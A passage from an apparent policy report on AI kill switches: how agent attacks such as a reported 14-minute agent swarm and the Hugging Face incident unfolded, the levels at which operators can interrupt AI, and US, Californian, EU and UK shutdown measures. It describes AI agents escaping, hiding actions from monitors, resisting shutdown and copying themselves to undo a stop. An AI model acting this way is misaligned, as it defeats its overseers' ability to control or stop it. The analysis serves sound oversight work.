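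The shortest time comes from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who was helping an unnamed company after an attack. In his account, summarised in Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*, a group of agents stole a large amount of data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes. Staff noticed about four and a half hours later, when systems began to fail. Nobody has verified this independently. If it is accurate, staff would have had to notice the attack about 19 times as fast to catch it before it was complete, and faster still to stop it. Bridges's rule would allow an operator about seven minutes, which is barely enough for a response from a control room.

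Recovery can take far longer than the event that caused the damage, as it did after the CrowdStrike update. In late November, a cyberattack that press reports describe as AI-powered hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. The government had not said who was responsible.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off attackers' accounts if it notices what they are doing. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities between January and April 2027.

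## Laws and technical plans for shutting down AI systems

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model everywhere at once, but every running copy depends on equipment that somebody controls. Each copy needs chips and electricity to run, a network connection to affect anything beyond its own computer, and passwords to use other people's services. Politicians call the means of stopping an AI system in an emergency a *kill switch*, but there are many possible switches, belonging to different people.

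### Where people can interrupt an AI system

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the options as of November 2026 and divides them into levels, from the hardware up to the software. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and might not be the company that developed the model. The table puts the levels into three groups and adds the main limits of each.

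| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and power | Data centre operators and owners of chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Copies running elsewhere |
| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies and an organisation's own IT staff | Block one internet address | Cut off many addresses | A system still running inside the closed-off network, or one that moves to a new address |
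| Software and access | The developer, or the business running an agent | Suspend one account | Stop the model for every customer | Copies that others run, and instructions already sent to other systems |

The right mechanism for stopping an AI system depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can close the account without affecting other customers. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, the owners of several mechanisms may have to act together, causing more disruption. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials ordering a stop first need to know where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. While Hugging Face was under attack, it could not have said where the attack was coming from, and only OpenAI could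 turn off the agents.

An agent's program and the model that chooses its actions often run on different computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises that emergency controls may need to stop the agent's program and also cut its link to the model, according to an opinion piece in Gulf News. Without the link, an agent that restarts has no model to choose its next action. Cutting the link would not work if the agent could reach another copy of the model.

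### Stopping an agent does not undo its actions

If an agent that handles a company's invoices starts paying a fraudulent supplier, stopping it may not cancel payment instructions it has already sent, a point the opinion piece makes with a similar case. Staff have to find out which payments have gone through and which they can still stop. Stopping an agent that edits customer records likewise does not correct the entries it got wrong.

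Suppose the agent sends ten $1,000 payments a minute, and the bank holds each one for 30 minutes, during which the company can cancel it. Staff stop the agent after 45 minutes, when it has sent 450 payments. If they immediately cancel every payment the bank is still holding, they recover the last 300 and the company loses $150,000. If they need ten more minutes to find the payments, they recover only 200 and the company loses $250,000, even though the agent has already stopped. The response time therefore includes the time it takes to cancel the payments. If the bank held payments for an hour, the company would lose nothing in either case.

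Even when a screen shows that the agent has stopped, connected services may still be carrying out its earlier instructions. The company can reduce this problem beforehand by letting the agent check invoices but not release money or change a supplier's bank details.

### One company's servers and the rest of the world

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He calls a worldwide stop "an almost impossible thing to do" in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer also believes local measures could have been enough to handle the incidents so far.

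A local stop works if people know where the system is running and can control those machines. The Indian Express (2026) points out that AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backup systems that save work during an outage. Cutting the power at one site might therefore only move the work to another. This objection is much weaker for a company that can stop its own model at all its sites. The newspaper also reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical, but it cites no survey.

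No company has that control over an open-weight model. Suppose 200 organisations each run a copy, and each has a 99% chance of obeying an order to stop. The chance that all of them stop is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

On average, two copies would keep running. The order would still remove about 99% of the danger if copies cannot install themselves on new computers. If they can, the two that remain may be enough to undo the shutdown, just as a few surviving cane toads would be enough to undo an eradication campaign.

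Governments could also ask cloud companies to cut off customers who run a dangerous model, but these companies may not know what their customers are running, and some organisations use their own chips. Vermeer has explored a more speculative response, in which "hunter/killer" AI agents find and disrupt a rogue system. These agents might have to break into computers without their owners' consent, and people would need a way to stop the agents too.

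### The cost of using the switch

Shutting down an AI model that people rely on does harm even when the model is dangerous. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. The Indian Express adds that the disruption could spread through closely connected systems such as power grids and finance.

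The people in charge have to weigh this cost before they know whether the alarm is genuine. If stopping costs C, the incident would do harm H, and the chance that it is real is p, stopping is worthwhile on average when

p × H > C.

If a shutdown costs $50 million in total and a real incident would do $1 billion of harm, shutting down makes sense whenever the chance of a real incident is above 5%. But a company that would lose $30 million by shutting down and expects to pay for only $60 million of the harm gains by waiting until the chance is above 50%. Vermeer says the incentives are "just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Stronger liability would narrow the gap between the two thresholds for companies that can afford to pay.

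A fallback system makes it easier to act on weak evidence. If an older version of the model could take over and reduce the total cost to $10 million, stopping would be worthwhile at any chance above 1%. This works only if the older version does not have the same fault. For example, switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would have only partly remedied Astra's supply-chain attacks, because Sol sometimes carried them out too.

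Companies can also respond in stages, for example by slowing a system down or removing its internet access. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is "an ecosystem of actions" and is hopeless without policies that companies set in advance.

One such policy is to make stopping the default. Gulf News reports that OpenAI says it should pause the activity behind its most severe monitoring alerts unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Nobody has to argue for a stop, which helps when no one wants to be responsible for an expensive false alarm. Thirty minutes is short compared with the three-day attack on Hugging Face, but too long to stop the 14-minute attack Kennedy described. The rule also applies only after a monitor raises an alert.

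### Chips that need permission to run

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests designing every data-centre chip to stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. This dead man's switch would let the authorities shut down a model running on these chips without finding each copy or relying on its owner to cooperate.

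The difficulty is avoiding accidental stops. If a chip needs a message every minute to keep running and one message in a million fails to arrive, the chip stops by accident about once every two years. A job that needs 10,000 chips at the same time would stop about every 100 minutes, if the failures were independent. Engineers could let a chip miss ten messages before it stops, which would almost eliminate random stops but add about ten minutes to the response time. This allowance would not help if the service that sends the messages failed for an hour, because every chip would stop together.

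An attacker could block the messages to cause the same failure, or forge them to keep a dangerous system running. The Indian Express raises a similar worry about hackers using a software kill switch. It also reports that redesigning chips could take years. Existing chips would still work without permission, and foreign buyers would have to trust whichever government sent the signal.

### Who could order a stop

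The table compares the main government measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who could order a stop | Trigger | How anyone would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident, as the bill defines it, has occurred | Audit after the company reports that it has obeyed |
| California's recommendations | Proposed | State officials | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Developers demonstrate a shutdown and independent auditors verify their plans |
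| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Law, but postponed | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | The provider's assessment before sale |
| NCSC advice in Britain | Voluntary | The organisation running the agent | The agent behaves unexpectedly | Each organisation decides |

#### The federal bill in the United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would cover companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and to cut off all users or specific ones. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring graded steps, including switching to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the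 risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary could order a stop only after an incident had occurred, but the bill does not require every incident to involve damage. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, but also interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last category covers almost any agent that ignores its instructions, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

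The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This might exclude many of the 2026 attacks, including the one on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking tests. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent leaves the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could rely on that phrase in an appeal. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

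A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could not afford to disobey for long. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the penalty unless the Attorney General also obtained a court order.

The bill does not itself require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so the first full test could come in an emergency. It may also not cover developers who only publish models for download, because it applies to hosted services and similar forms of access. The department would have to consider how companies release their models when it updated the definitions, but its orders could not recall copies already downloaded.

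On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require an AI kill switch, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. McEachran describes two later proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

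#### California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), the shutdown requirement covered only models a company directly controlled, so developers would not have had to stop copies run by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, citing the risk to innovation and the danger from smaller models, which the bill exempted.

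OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised SB 1047. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) quotes a complaint about the bill's "technically infeasible requirements". If the complaint was about the shutdown duty, it is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's view that local cut-offs are trivial, but it may have been about the bill's other requirements.

Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order gave officials and experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require companies to install a switch. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) adds that an independent organisation was to verify continually that the switch worked.

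The experts' recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state could do so when an AI system poses an imminent danger that its developer cannot or will not contain. The state could therefore act before any harm occurred. But an order to a developer that cannot contain its system would achieve nothing. The state would have to reach another company that could cut the system off, such as a data centre operator or an internet provider, and some of those are outside California.

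The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under a similar rule in Australia, OpenAI would have told the government about the Medicare portal sooner, but it would still have taken weeks to find out about the incident itself. Even 48 hours is much longer than the 5 hours and 18 minutes GPT-6.2 Astra took for its fastest break-in, so a government order is more useful against a danger that continues for days than against a single fast attack.

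Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down. The state would license the auditors, and the experts suggest that officials might assign them instead of letting AI companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar conflict of interest, which Congress reduced in 1852 by paying them salaries.

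Even an independent auditor would need many trials. If a company practised a full shutdown every three months, it would take more than seven years to reach the 29 successes in a row that make a failure rate above 10% unlikely. The company could practise more often at one data centre or with a few users, but that would not test whether everyone could act together.

In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

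#### The European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the person who oversees a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the power to stop it. The provider must build in a stop button or similar procedure, and in most cases assesses its own compliance. A working button can meet this requirement even if the overseer rarely notices when to press it, which was Green's objection to such rules.

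Providers do not have to comply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 also works poorly for a model that thousands of companies build on, because each overseer can stop only one company's system. The act separately lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer for failing to comply.

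#### Britain

In September, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes the objection that superintelligences created in the United States would still steamroll Britain. A British order could do little about a model on American servers beyond blocking access from Britain. The objection is weaker against a power to shut down data centres and agents in Britain, where a local stop could work.

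The NCSC's advice of 20 August is for organisations that build or run AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. DIGIT reports that they should always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach. For riskier uses, they should name the people responsible for an agent and monitor it in real time. These precautions address the main weaknesses in the AI Security Institute's July exercise.

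In May the NCSC joined the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and others in advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks. An organisation that does so can stop an agent on weak evidence of a problem without much disruption, because little depends on the agent and employees still know how to do the work themselves.
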